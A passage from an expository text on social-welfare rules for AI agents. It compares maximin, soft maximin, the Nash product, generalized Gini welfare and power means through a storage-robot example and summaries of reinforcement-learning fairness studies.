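The usual measure is the price of fairness, (S − F)/S, where S is the highest possible total and F is the total under the fair choice. Maximin on levels gives up 2/27 of the highest possible total in the storage example, or about 7 percent, and 44 percent in the lift example. Earlier worst-case results allow this share to approach 100 percent as the number of people grows.

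In *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, Glazner and Leshem (2026) study typical cases instead. They allocate indivisible items to N people and draw each person's value for each item independently from the same distribution. If the number of items grows in proportion to N, and the values have an upper limit or are rarely extreme, the price of maximin tends to zero.

Their argument is easiest to follow with one item per person. Draw a link between a person and an item whenever she values it at τ or more. Everyone can get an item worth at least τ exactly when the links allow all the people and items to pair off. A theorem about random graphs says that this almost always works once each link has a probability slightly above ln N / N. The lowest level under maximin is therefore close to

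F⁻¹(1 − ln N / N).

With 1,000 people and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives about 0.993. Nobody can get more than 1, so putting the worst-off person first lowers the average by less than 1 percent. The guarantee is weaker when values have no upper limit. If they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the formula gives about 5.0, compared with an average of about 7.5 when each item goes to whoever values it most. This guarantees only that the average falls by less than about a third, and Glazner and Leshem note that convergence can be very slow.

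The result doesn't carry over to people like Dee, who are systematically worse placed than others. It assumes that utilities are drawn independently from one distribution, so nobody is disadvantaged from the start. Glazner and Leshem leave unequal and dependent utilities to future work. One of the *DECAF* environments illustrates the difference. Five agents compete for one resource at each of 100 steps, and giving it to agent i is worth 0.2 · i to the decision-maker. The highest total is 100, with agent 5 getting everything. Equal shares bring the total down to 60, which is 40 percent less, and playing for longer doesn't reduce that percentage.

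In another *DECAF* environment, four agents share a job for 100 steps, and nobody works for one step at each handover. A competing method reached a total of 99.9 but left the worst-off agent with 0. A *DECAF* method that penalized variance reached a total of 96, with the worst-off agent at 22.7. The fairer split lowered the total by only about 4 because every agent was equally good at the job.

### Why maximin is hard to learn

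*DECAF* rewards its agents at each step for the change in the fairness score. It calls maximin a hard objective to learn because that score changes only when the worst-off agent improves. If four agents have levels of 10, 10, 10 and 4, the fairness reward stays at zero however much the first three gain. If two agents are tied at 4, helping just one of them also leaves the reward at zero. An agent that learns by trial and error gets little guidance from a reward that is nearly always zero.

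*DECAF* therefore divides the reward unequally. Suppose the lowest of four agents rises from 4 to 6. An equal split of the 2-point gain would give each agent 0.5 points. *DECAF*'s formula gives 1.5 to the agent that was lowest and about 0.17 to each of the others, so the agent whose action mattered gets a clearer signal. But the shares add up to the rise in the minimum, so they are all zero whenever the minimum doesn't move. Agents trained this way became fairer than agents trained only on the total. *DECAF* doesn't measure how much longer maximin takes to learn than other rules, so the difficulty of learning it is a plausible explanation for the design rather than an experimental finding.

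### Soft maximin

A smooth function can keep most of the priority for the worst-off while still responding to everyone else. Smith and colleagues test several such functions, each of which adds up transformed scores. The simplest is

f(x) = 1 − e^(−cx),

where x is the change compared with doing nothing and c sets how sharply losses count. A loss of L then costs e^(cL) − 1. This is another concave transform, but it applies to changes from a baseline and not to welfare levels. For the storage plans, the total costs are:

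| c | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.073 | 0.081 | 0.091 | Plan 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.05 | Plan 2 |
| 1 | 1,096 | 25.6 | 57.3 | Plan 2 |

When c is small, the function is almost a straight line and the robot follows the sum rule. It switches to maximin's choice when c reaches about 0.05, but the number of people affected still matters. With c = 1, about 109,000 visitors losing 0.01 points each would outweigh Cem's loss of 7, compared with 700 under the plain sum.

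The simple function can't rise above 1, so it gives almost no extra credit for large gains. Smith and colleagues therefore propose a version that keeps the exponential for losses and uses ln(cx + 1) for gains. They tested their functions against an existing method, which gives safety priority up to a fixed threshold, in four small gridworlds where an agent had to balance a task against a safety goal. After training, the best of the new functions and the threshold method performed almost equally well. During training, the version with the logarithm did well in more settings than any other, but no method was clearly best. The experiment had two objectives and one agent, so it is weak evidence about how these functions would treat a group of people.

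The scale of the inputs can greatly affect the results. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the task reward by 100 in a world with breakable bottles, the simple exponential's average score during training fell from 4.6 to −16.3, while the score of the version with the logarithm fell only from 5.6 to 5.4. The logarithm applies only to gains, so it doesn't protect against scaling errors in someone's losses. A program that returns Cem's values multiplied by 10 has the same effect as raising c tenfold for Cem alone.

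## Multiplying people's welfare together

If a program returns Cem's values multiplied by 10, the robot may choose a different plan under the sum rule, leximin or soft maximin. The Nash product avoids this problem. It multiplies everyone's gains, xᵢ − dᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's welfare level and dᵢ is her disagreement point. With every disagreement point at zero, the storage plans have these scores:

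| | Product | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 10 · 10 · 3 · 4 = 1,200 | 7.09 |
| Plan 2 | 8 · 8 · 8 · 2 = 1,024 | 6.93 |
| Plan 3 | 7 · 7 · 7 · 4 = 1,372 | 7.22 |

The robot picks Plan 3. Multiplying Cem's values by 10 makes all three products 10 times as large, so Plan 3 still wins.

The last column adds up ln(xᵢ − dᵢ) over the four people, which ranks plans in the same order as the product. In this form, the rule applies a concave transform to each person's gain, like the square root or −1/x. An extra point for person i is worth about 1/(xᵢ − dᵢ), which is a quarter for Dee at 4 and a tenth for Ana at 10. The score therefore depends on the proportional change in each person's gain. Moving from Plan 3 to Plan 1 multiplies Ana's and Ben's gains by 10/7 each and Cem's by 3/7. The product of these factors is about 0.87, so Plan 1 scores lower.

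The Nash product gives the worse-off more weight than the sum rule does, but not absolute priority. Maximin favoured raising Dee from 4 to 4.1 even though this lowered the other three from 10 to 5 each. Under the Nash rule, the product would fall from 4,000 to about 513, so the robot leaves the boxes in the lift. Many small losses can still outweigh a grave one. If visitors to the public passage start at 10 and lose 0.01 each, it takes more than 1,203 of them to outweigh Cem's fall from 10 to 3, compared with more than 700 under the sum rule. *FairDICE* (2025) uses α-fairness, which approaches the sum as α nears 0, equals the Nash product at α = 1 and approaches maximin as α grows.

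### From bargaining to social welfare

The product comes from bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash asked what two people should agree on if each gets a known amount when they fail to agree. His solution, like the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives instead of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution's individual monotonicity. Independence here means that removing options that were not chosen does not change the choice. Arrow's theorem uses the same name for a different axiom, which concerns rankings.

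The proof shows why the rule multiplies people's welfare. Suppose Ana and Ben can agree on any of several outcomes or on a lottery over those outcomes.

1. Take the outcome with the largest product of gains, and choose units so that each of them gains exactly 1 there.
2. No available outcome can then have total gains above 2. If one did, with gains of 1 + a and 1 + b and a + b above zero, they could agree on a lottery that gives that outcome with a small probability ε and (1, 1) otherwise. Its product would be 1 + ε(a + b) + ε²ab, which is above 1 for a small enough ε. But the largest product is 1.
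3. Now imagine that Ana and Ben could also choose any other pair of gains that adds up to 2 or less. Their positions would be identical, so symmetry and Pareto optimality would select (1, 1).
4. Take the imaginary options away again. The outcome (1, 1) is still available, so it is still the choice, and scale invariance allows a return to the original units.

Under maximin relative improvement, the robot switched from Plan 3 to Plan 2 because it could have given Cem everyone else's rooms, an option it would never have used. The condition about removing options prevents this. Under the Nash product, that option scores only 1 · 1 · 20 · 1 = 20 and doesn't affect how the other options compare.

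In exchange, Nash's solution violates individual monotonicity. Suppose Ana and Ben can gain 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 7.5 each. The product rule selects 7.5 each, for a product of 56.25. If we add an option that gives Ana 10 and Ben 7, the rule selects it because its product is 70. Ben's gain drops from 7.5 to 7, even though the most Ana could get is still 10. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would instead use a lottery that gives each of them an expected gain of about 7.7.

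Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, turned the bargaining solution into a rule for ranking outcomes for a whole society. They replaced the result of failed negotiations with an origin, one of the worst states for everybody. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, says that only their function satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The independence condition must be the weakened form from the theorem on comparability, with the origin as the benchmark.

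Whether welfare is measured from an origin or from the outcome of a failed negotiation matters for bystanders. In bargaining, someone who would do well without a deal can hold out for more, so the solution reflects bargaining power. Bystanders don't negotiate with the robot, and a designer has no obvious reason to give less to those with more to lose.

### Units don't matter, but zeros do

Suppose the designer moves Cem's disagreement point from 0 to −5 and leaves the other three at 0. Cem's gains under the three plans become 8, 13 and 12.

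| Cem's disagreement point | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1,024 | 1,372 | Plan 3 |
| −5 | 3,200 | 1,664 | 2,352 | Plan 1 |

The robot now fills Cem's workshop. His levels are the same as before, but a fall from 7 to 3 is a 57 percent loss if his disagreement point is 0 and a 33 percent loss if it is −5. The choice changes once his disagreement point drops below about −0.84.

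Cem's behavior reveals neither the zero point nor the units of his values. A designer can solve the zero-point problem by choosing a real outcome as the disagreement point, such as a building that nobody can use, and reading its value from each person's value function. If the program has added a constant to all of Cem's values, the constant appears in both xᵢ and dᵢ and cancels. But the designer must still choose the outcome, and the calculation above shows how much the result can depend on that choice.

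### People at or near zero

Since a point is worth 1/(xᵢ − dᵢ), its weight grows without limit as a person approaches her disagreement point, and maximizing the Nash product can then require sacrifices as extreme as those under maximin. In the lift example, suppose Dee starts at 0.01 instead of 4. Clearing the boxes would raise her to 0.11, which multiplies the product by 11. It would also halve the levels of the other three, which multiplies the product by 1/8. The product rises overall, so the robot now clears the boxes, taking 15 points from the other three to give Dee 0.1.

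The product can't distinguish between plans if one person's level is always zero. If Dee has a level of 0 whatever the robot does, every plan scores 0, whether the other three end up at 10 or at 1. Negative levels can make a worse outcome score higher, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. If Ana and Ben end up at −5 each, they contribute a factor of 25 to the product, more than the 9 they would contribute at 3 each.

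Peng, Tian and Fain (2023), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give an example that shows both the appeal of the rule and this weakness. A robot taxi has time for three rides in neighborhood A, one ride in each neighborhood, or two rides in neighborhood B. No weighted sum with positive weights w_A and w_B can make it serve both, because one ride in each beats three in A only if w_B is more than twice w_A, and beats two in B only if w_A is more than w_B. The Nash product picks one ride in each, because that product is 1 and the others are 0. But it would make the same choice if the taxi could give 3,000 rides in A instead of three.

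One repair is to add a constant c to every gain before multiplying. Peng and colleagues do this in their experiments by training on the sum of ln(rᵢ + 0.00000001), where rᵢ is the total reward from passenger group i. A constant this small keeps the logarithm finite but barely weakens the priority for groups with totals near zero. Raising one group's total from 0 to 1 counts as much as multiplying another's by about 100 million.

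A larger constant reduces the priority but makes the choice depend on units again. With c = 5, the storage plans score 16,200, 15,379 and 15,552, so the robot picks Plan 1, as it does under the sum rule. If Cem's values are multiplied by 10 and c stays at 5, the scores become 70,875, 100,555 and 97,200, and the robot picks Plan 2.

Another repair is to get as many people above zero as possible and only then maximize the product of their gains. This keeps the rule usable when somebody must end up at zero, but the first step depends only on how many people are above zero, not on how far above it they are. Levels of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01 would beat 10, 10, 10 and 0, because four people are above zero instead of three. Units can also matter again, because if one plan leaves only Ana above zero and another leaves only Ben, the robot has to compare her gain with his.

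### Why the robot can't multiply losses

A designer who wants to penalize harm might use each person's value before the robot acts as that person's disagreement point. Whether the penalty discourages harm would then depend on whether the number of bystanders is odd or even. The storage plans only make people worse off, so each factor is zero or negative. With four bystanders, losses of 2 each give a score of (−2)⁴ = 16 and losses of 3 each give (−3)⁴ = 81, so a robot that maximizes the score would choose the larger losses. With three bystanders, the same losses would give −8 and −27, and the robot would choose the smaller ones.

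Dropping the minus signs and minimizing the product of losses doesn't help either. Plan 2 then scores 16, while Plans 1 and 3 get the best possible score, 0, because each leaves somebody unharmed. The robot could take 9 points from Ana, Ben and Cem and still score 0 if it didn't harm Dee.

The problem remains when everyone loses something. Four losses of 2 multiply to 16, but losses of 5, 1, 1 and 1 multiply to only 5, although both sets add up to 8. Halving a loss of 0.02 improves the score as much as halving a loss of 8, so reducing a loss by a given amount improves the score most for the people the robot has harmed least. Multiplying gains, as the Nash product does, has the opposite effect.

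Economists find a similar difference between dividing goods and dividing bads. In competitive division, everyone gets an equal budget, and prices adjust until people's preferred purchases use up everything available. For goods, under standard assumptions, this maximizes the Nash product and gives a unique list of utilities. Anna Bogomolnaia and co-authors (2017) found that when there are only bads, such as chores, the competitive divisions are critical points of the product of people's losses. These are efficient divisions at which a slight shift of burdens leaves the product almost unchanged. There may be several, and any rule for choosing one is discontinuous, so a tiny change in how much someone dislikes a chore can make the result jump.

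Minimizing the product of people's losses fails because it can put all the loss on one person. Suppose Ana and Ben must share 8 points of loss, and Ana bears L of them. The product L · (8 − L) is largest at the equal split, L = 4, and smallest when one person bears all 8 points. Maximizing the product gives the equal split, but only because the total is fixed. If the robot could also cause more harm, maximizing the product would give it a reason to do so.

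### Disagreement points for a harm penalty

The product works for a harm penalty if each person's disagreement point is below any level at which the robot might leave her. The benchmark in the theorem that Shilov and colleagues summarize plays this role. Several choices are possible, and they lead to different plans:

| Disagreement point | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
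| A building that nobody can use (0 for everyone) | 1,200 | 1,024 | 1,372 | Plan 3 |
| A minimum acceptable level of 1 for everyone | 486 | 343 | 648 | Plan 3 |
| Each person's worst level under the three plans | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 10 points below each person's starting value | 3,000 | 4,096 | 3,430 | Plan 2 |

A building that nobody can use is close to Nakamura and Kaneko's origin. Setting the origin at a minimum acceptable level instead gives people stronger protection, because the weight of a person's losses rises steeply as she approaches it. The designer then has to choose that minimum and ensure that the robot can keep everyone above it.

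Using each person's worst level as their disagreement point needs no outside information, but every storage plan is the worst for somebody, so all three score 0. If we bring back Plan 4, in which the robot shuts Ana and Ben in, their disagreement points drop to −20. Plan 3 then scores 5,832, while the others still score 0. As with range normalization, the result depends on an option the robot would never choose.

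Setting the disagreement point a fixed distance below each person's starting value turns the product into a rule about losses. Each person has an allowance of 10 points, and the robot multiplies what is left of the four allowances. Dee's low starting level no longer matters, and the robot picks Plan 2, as it does under maximin on losses. If the allowance is above about 22.6 points, Cem's loss of 7 is small enough relative to it that the robot switches to Plan 1, the choice under the sum rule. A common allowance also requires common units. If Cem's values are on a scale 10 times as large, his loss under Plan 1 becomes 70, which exceeds an allowance of 10. To avoid this, the designer could define the allowance as a real event, such as losing the use of one's room for a month, and use each person's value function to find how much they would lose from it.

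A person's starting value can serve as her disagreement point only if the robot can make everyone better off. Han and colleagues can use starting values this way because they assume that some prediction formula is better than the baseline for every group. Requiring every group to gain would then also keep each one from falling below the baseline. A storage robot that can only take up space has no plan that makes everyone better off.

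The logarithmic form is the better one to add to a considerate agent's reward. Under the raw product, Plan 3 beats Plan 1 by 172 points, or by 1,720 if Cem's values are 10 times as large, so his units affect how much of its own reward the robot will give up. With logarithms, the difference is 0.13 in both cases, because multiplying his values by 10 only adds ln 10 to every plan's score. That constant doesn't affect the robot's behavior as long as the robot is sure to finish its task and doesn't discount later rewards.

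### An equal chance or an equal result

A value function is an average over possible outcomes, and multiplying averages isn't the same as averaging products. *AETDICE* (2026) gives an example with two objectives, which can stand for Ana's and Ben's welfare. Two lopsided actions each have a product of 9, and a third action has a product of 16. If the agent tosses a coin between the lopsided actions, the product of the expected returns is 25, so the coin toss ranks highest by that measure, even though the product of what Ana and Ben actually get is 9 whichever way the coin lands.

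For instance, the lopsided actions could give Ana and Ben 9 and 1, or 1 and 9, and the third action could give them 4 each. Tossing a coin between the lopsided actions gives both an expected return of 5 but always leaves one of them with 1. A considerate agent that multiplies value functions would toss the coin. Someone who shares Diamond's view that a fair chance matters might accept that, but a designer who wants to prevent a very bad outcome for either person would not. To choose the even result, the robot has to average the logarithms of people's actual results, which requires the probability of each result, and the value functions contain only the averages.

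### Experiments with the Nash product

In a 2022 preprint, Fan and co-authors adapted Q-learning to the Nash product. Their agent tracks how much reward each person has received so far, so it can favor someone who has received little. In their experiments, it achieved a higher Nash product than agents that maximized a weighted sum, mixed several weighted-sum policies, or chose actions without considering past rewards.

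Peng and colleagues later used this method as a baseline for their own. In their simulation, a taxi on a 15-by-15 grid carries one passenger at a time and has 100 steps to serve two to five queues. The score is the geometric mean of the queues' rewards, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | 2 queues | 3 queues | 4 queues | 5 queues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' planning method | 7.56 | 5.00 | 2.19 | 2.31 |
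| Fan and co-authors' Q-learning | 5.34 | 2.80 | 1.60 | 1.18 |
| Switching at fixed intervals between policies planned for one queue each | 6.41 | 3.46 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Switching at fixed intervals between policies learned for one queue each | 5.14 | 3.25 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Q-learning did better than either switching method with four or five queues, but not with three. The planning method scored highest throughout, but it is given the grid's workings in advance, while Q-learning learns them by trial and error. The gap between their scores therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

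The zeros in the last row exaggerate how badly the sum rule did. They mean that in every run at least one queue got no rides, not that the taxi stood still. On another measure, close to the ordinary average, the equal-weight sum scored 7.83 with two queues and the planning method scored 9.63. The taxi example also has an obvious disagreement point, since a queue that gets no rides has a reward of zero. A bystander whose workshop the robot might fill has no natural zero, and the experiment doesn't test how much the choice of disagreement point matters.

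*Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) compares the Nash product more directly with the sum. A program learns from people's choices between pairs of options and has to find a policy that suits several users. With randomly generated preferences, programs that maximized the Nash product had less inequality than the best utilitarian programs and left the worst-off user better off. On those two measures, they came close to a policy that treats users evenly but inefficiently. The utilitarian programs did achieve high total welfare.

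The product can also show who benefits from a higher total, even when it isn't used in training. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of agents in three games where selfish behavior leaves everyone worse off. Their most productive versions often left one agent with almost nothing, so they selected versions by both Nash welfare and the total. In a game where shared apples grow back only if agents leave some uneaten, the agents that could see each other's rewards had the highest total, but almost all of the extra production went to one agent and Nash welfare did not improve.

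Williams found no detectable advantage for the product when training language models. He scored responses on 12 principles, such as factuality and toxicity, and combined the scores in several ways, including a weighted sum, the minimum and the geometric mean. He then trained a small model, GPT-2-medium, on each combination. When GPT-4-Turbo compared the resulting models' responses, the differences were indistinguishable from noise. Some of the principles were fairly strongly correlated, and a response that scores well on all of them will do well under any of these rules. In the storage example, Cem's interests conflict with his neighbours', so the result is weak evidence that the choice of rule wouldn't matter there.

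## Rules between the sum and maximin

The Nash product gives the worse-off more protection than the sum rule and less than maximin, but a designer can't adjust how much. Generalized Gini welfare lets the designer set the amount of protection with a list of weights, and power means do so with a single exponent.

### Weights that follow rank

The economist John Weymark set out generalized Gini welfare in 1981. The score is a weighted sum of people's levels or losses, with the largest weight, w₁, on the lowest level or the largest loss. The best option has the highest score when the rule is applied to levels, and the lowest when it is applied to losses. If the weights add up to 1, the score is a weighted average.

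| Weights | Levels: Plans 1, 2, 3 | Choice | Losses: Plans 1, 2, 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 (the sum rule) | 6.75, 6.5, 6.25 | Plan 1 | 1.75, 2.0, 2.25 | Plan 1 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 6.1, 6.2, 6.1 | Plan 2 | 2.1, 2.0, 2.4 | Plan 2 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 5.4, 5.6, 5.8 | Plan 3 | 2.8, 2.0, 2.7 | Plan 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (maximin) | 3, 2, 4 | Plan 3 | 7, 2, 3 | Plan 2 |

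On losses, Plan 1 scores 7w₁ and Plan 2 always scores 2, so the robot fills Cem's workshop only when w₁ is below 2/7, or about 0.286. The sum rule's equal weights put w₁ at 0.25, so a small increase is enough to save the workshop. Plan 3 never wins on losses, because it would need a weight above 1/3 on the smallest loss.

When applied to levels, a rule between the sum and maximin can pick a plan that neither of them would. Weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 narrowly favour Plan 2, which maximin ranks last. Plan 2 leaves Dee at 2 but everyone else at 8, so it does well under weights that count the second-lowest level as much as the lowest.

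### The transfer principle

In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Siddique, Weng and Zimmer introduced the problem of training an agent to maximize generalized Gini welfare. They chose the rule partly because it satisfies the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, which holds that an outcome improves when some welfare moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, provided the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

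Suppose the robot can take 1 point from Ana, who is at 10, and give it to Dee, who is at 4, while Ben and Cem stay at 10. The sum stays at 34. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, from worst-off to best-off, the weighted score rises from 7.6 to 7.7. The maximin score also rises, from 4 to 5, but it wouldn't change if the transfer were between two people who both stay above Dee. For the weighted score to rise with every such transfer, the weights have to fall at each rank, as Siddique and colleagues require.

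The weights also determine how much waste the robot will accept in a transfer. With a weight of 0.4 on the worst-off person and 0.1 on the best-off, it will take up to 4 points from the best-off person to give the worst-off person 1, as long as nobody changes rank. Maximin has no such limit. In the lift example, where Dee gains 0.1 and the other three lose 5 each, the weighted score falls from 7.6 to 4.64, so the robot leaves the boxes in the lift.

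The principle can support opposite changes depending on whether the designer applies it to losses or levels. Under Plan 3, Ana loses 3 points and Dee loses nothing. Moving 1 point of loss from Ana to Dee spreads the harm more evenly, and the weighted loss falls from 2.7 to 2.6. But this move raises Ana's level from 7 to 8 and lowers Dee's from 4 to 3, so the score on levels falls from 5.8 to 5.5.

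With larger groups, the result depends on how quickly the weights shrink. Suppose again that the robot can either fill Cem's workshop, which costs him 7 points, or delay visitors in the public passage, who lose 0.01 each. If the weights fall in equal steps (n, n − 1, ..., 1), it takes about 1,400 visitors to outweigh Cem, twice as many as under the sum rule. If each weight is half the one before, no number of visitors is enough, because their weighted losses total less than 0.02, while Cem's loss counts as 7. A crowd can then outweigh him only if each member loses more than 3.5 points, half his loss.

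Halving the weight for each successive person therefore has an effect similar to limited aggregation, but the weighted loss hardly depends on how many people the robot harms. It is 3 when two people lose 2 points each and only about 4 when 400 people do.

### When two people change places

One objection to rank weights is that they jump. If Cem falls just below Dee, the two swap weights, which abruptly changes how much another point for either of them adds to the score. The score itself doesn't jump, because they have the same level when they swap. Siddique and colleagues show this by writing the score as the lowest total that any assignment of the weights to people can produce.

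Suppose the robot can split the crates between Cem's workshop and the shared room, and the rule gives a weight of 0.7 to the worst-off person and 0.1 to each of the other three. This is a version of what Siddique and colleagues call regularized maximin. As crates move into the workshop, Cem loses 4 points for every 3 that Ana and Ben each gain. While Cem is better off than Dee, each point he loses counts the same as each point they gain, so the robot keeps moving crates. Once three quarters of the crates are in the workshop, Cem is level with Dee at 4 points. Any further loss to Cem would count seven times as much, so the robot stops.

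The rule allows Cem to drop from 10 to 4 but then forbids a further drop to 3.9. Weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 avoid this result because Cem's losses have a weight of 0.3 while he is second-lowest, which is enough to keep the workshop empty. But his weight still changes in steps when his rank changes.

With rank weights, the robot's choice between two people's outcomes can also depend on how well off a third person is, even if the robot doesn't affect that person. Take three people, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 from worst off to best off, and suppose the robot can leave Ana at 14 and Cem at 3 or leave both at 7. If Dee is at 2 either way, the unequal option scores 26 and the equal one 27, so the robot leaves both at 7. If Dee is at 15 either way, the unequal option scores 52 and the equal one 50, so the robot picks the unequal option, which leaves Cem 4 points worse off than when Dee is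 at 2.

### Power means

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, rules out this dependence on Dee with an axiom called independence of unconcerned agents. If two options leave someone equally well off, her level must not affect which option ranks higher. Cousins combines this with several other axioms: more welfare is better, names don't matter, small changes in levels don't make the ranking jump, and doubling everyone's level doubles the score. If the score must also be 1 when everyone is at 1, only the power means remain:

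M_p(x) = ( (x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n )^(1/p).

When the exponent p is 1, the power mean is the average, which ranks plans like the sum rule. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks plans like the Nash product. As p goes to minus infinity, it approaches the lowest level, which maximin uses to rank plans. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses the same family to design voting rules for different ideas of social welfare. *FairDICE* uses the α-fairness family, which ranks plans the same way when p = 1 − α.

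Power means are concave transforms with one extra step, which converts the total back into the original units. A person's weight depends on her own level, not her rank, so it changes gradually. Cousins proves that a power mean of welfare satisfies the transfer principle only if p is at most 1. If p is above 1, the score rises when welfare moves from the worse-off to the better-off.

For the storage plans, the robot picks Plan 1 when the exponent p is above about 0.29 and Plan 3 when it is below. With only a few plans, the choice can change abruptly even though the weights vary smoothly. Lowering p from 0.30 to 0.28, for example, leaves Cem at 7 instead of 3.

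Raising the exponent α may also not always make a trained agent fairer. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) trained groups of agents in two games, including one where they harvest apples. Higher values of α mostly gave more equal results, but one method did not follow this pattern in the apple game at α = 1.5. The paper suggests that difficult tuning was the cause. A designer who raises α should therefore check whether the trained agent has become fairer.

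### Exponents for losses

Losses need a different range of exponents. Cousins calls an aggregate of losses "malfare" and reverses the transfer principle for it: moving a loss from someone who bears more to someone who bears less must not raise the score. A power mean meets this condition only if p is at least 1. These are the scores for the storage plans, where the lowest wins:

| Exponent | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Choice |
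|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 2 | 1.69 | Plan 1 |
| 1 (the sum rule) | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 | Plan 1 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.60 | Plan 2 |
| Infinity (maximin on losses) | 7 | 2 | 3 | Plan 2 |

Plans 1 and 2 tie when 7^p / 4 = 2^p, or 3.5^p = 4, which gives p = ln 4 / ln 3.5, about 1.11. Above that exponent, the robot lines the corridor. An exponent of 0.5 protects the worse-off when applied to levels, but when applied to losses it favors putting the whole loss on Cem much more strongly.

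The exponent still matters above 1.11 if many people each lose a little. With p = 2, more than 490,000 visitors losing 0.01 points each would outweigh Cem's loss of 7. Only maximin on losses prevents this however many visitors there are.

Most power means of welfare need numbers that aren't negative, so a designer who wanted to turn losses into gains and use the welfare formula would have to subtract each loss from some constant. Cousins points out that this generally leads to a different rule. The 10-point allowance that made the Nash product usable for losses is such a constant, and changing it changed the robot's choice. The sum rule and maximin are exceptions, since any common constant leaves their rankings unchanged. Working with losses directly avoids the problem because a loss of zero already means that the person is no worse off than at her baseline.

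A side-effect penalty that uses power means needs a cap on each person's gains. Otherwise, with p = 2, a gain of 5 would enter the formula as (−5)² = 25 and count as much as a loss of 5.

Dividing by n also causes a problem when the robot weighs the penalty against its own reward. With p = 2, Plan 1 scores 3.5 among four people. If the designer adds 96 people whom no plan affects, the score drops to 0.7, although Cem still loses 7 points. The ranking of the plans stays the same, but the robot will give up only a fifth as much of its own reward to avoid Plan 1. Without the division, Plan 1 scores 7 however many unaffected people the designer lists.

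### Experiments with rank weights

Siddique and colleagues tested generalized Gini welfare in three simulations, with each weight half the one before.

| Simulation | Who or what has a separate reward | What the agent controls |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Sea otters and the abalone they eat | Anti-poaching measures, and introducing or controlling otters |
| Traffic | Four directions at one intersection | The traffic lights |
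| Data center | 16 computers on one network | Each computer's bandwidth |

The experiments used three standard learning algorithms for conservation and traffic and two for the data center. Each algorithm had an ordinary version that maximizes the average and a version that maximizes generalized Gini welfare. The results are averages over 50 runs for conservation and traffic and 20 for the data center.

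In all three simulations, the Gini versions had higher Gini welfare than the ordinary ones. This shows that the training worked, but it is little evidence about the rule, because the Gini versions were trained on that score. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), a more independent measure of inequality, was also lower in the Gini versions. In the conservation simulation, the scarcer species ended up at a higher density. The Gini versions had a lower average, though Siddique and colleagues describe the reduction as limited in the traffic simulation. They repeated the conservation test with each weight a tenth of the one before and drew similar conclusions.

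The experiments don't show whether generalized Gini welfare is better than maximin, because they compare it only with the average and with simple fixed and random policies. The conservation model used in the experiments originally rewarded the agent for the smaller of the two species' scores, so a maximin version was readily available. All three tasks also reward the agent for what it gives its users, and none involves a separate goal whose side effects fall on bystanders.

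A designer who changes the weights after such training has to train the agent again. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by training one neural network on many lists of weights. The network takes the weights as an input, so an operator can change them later. The paper tests three versions of the method on the conservation problem, on a grid with gold, gems and stones, and on an online store that advertises seven products.

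One version also counts what each objective has already received. In the paper's example, two objectives have 10 and 0 points so far, and the rule gives a weight of 0.8 to the lower number and 0.2 to the higher. The agent can add either 0 and 10 or 5 and 5. If only the new points count, adding 5 and 5 scores 5 and adding 0 and 10 scores 2. If past points count too, adding 0 and 10 scores higher, because it brings the totals to 10 and 10, for a score of 10, while adding 5 and 5 brings them to 15 and 5, for a score of 7.

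All three versions had higher welfare scores than existing methods that learn many policies at once. Over five runs, the version that both tracks past rewards and chooses actions at random also had the highest hypervolume in each domain. Hypervolume measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs a set of policies covers. The lead was large on the grid (24.4 against 17.5 for the best existing method) but negligible in the store (10.62 against 10.55, with error margins of about 2). Hypervolume doesn't measure fairness, so these figures show mainly that making the policies fairer didn't reduce their variety.

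The paper tested whether the network could handle new weights by running it on the two species with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.9 and 0.1. The new methods gave more balanced densities than the older one they built on. But generalized Gini welfare always gives the larger weight to whichever species is worse off, so the two unequal settings are the same rule once the weights are sorted. The test therefore covers only two distinct rules, which makes it weaker evidence of flexibility than three would be.

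### Portfolios of policies

An operator choosing weights or an exponent needs to know what each choice would do. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) note in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that choosing an exponent is hard for decision-makers, partly because a small change can lead to a very different policy. They propose showing decision-makers a portfolio, a short list of policies in which at least one reaches a chosen fraction of the best possible score, such as 90 percent, for each exponent from minus infinity to 1.

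Their algorithm builds the list from the maximin end:

1. Start at p = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of people and α is the chosen fraction. At this exponent, the score is at most 1/α times the lowest level, so the best policy here is also good enough for every lower exponent.
2. Search for a higher exponent up to which that policy still reaches the fraction α.
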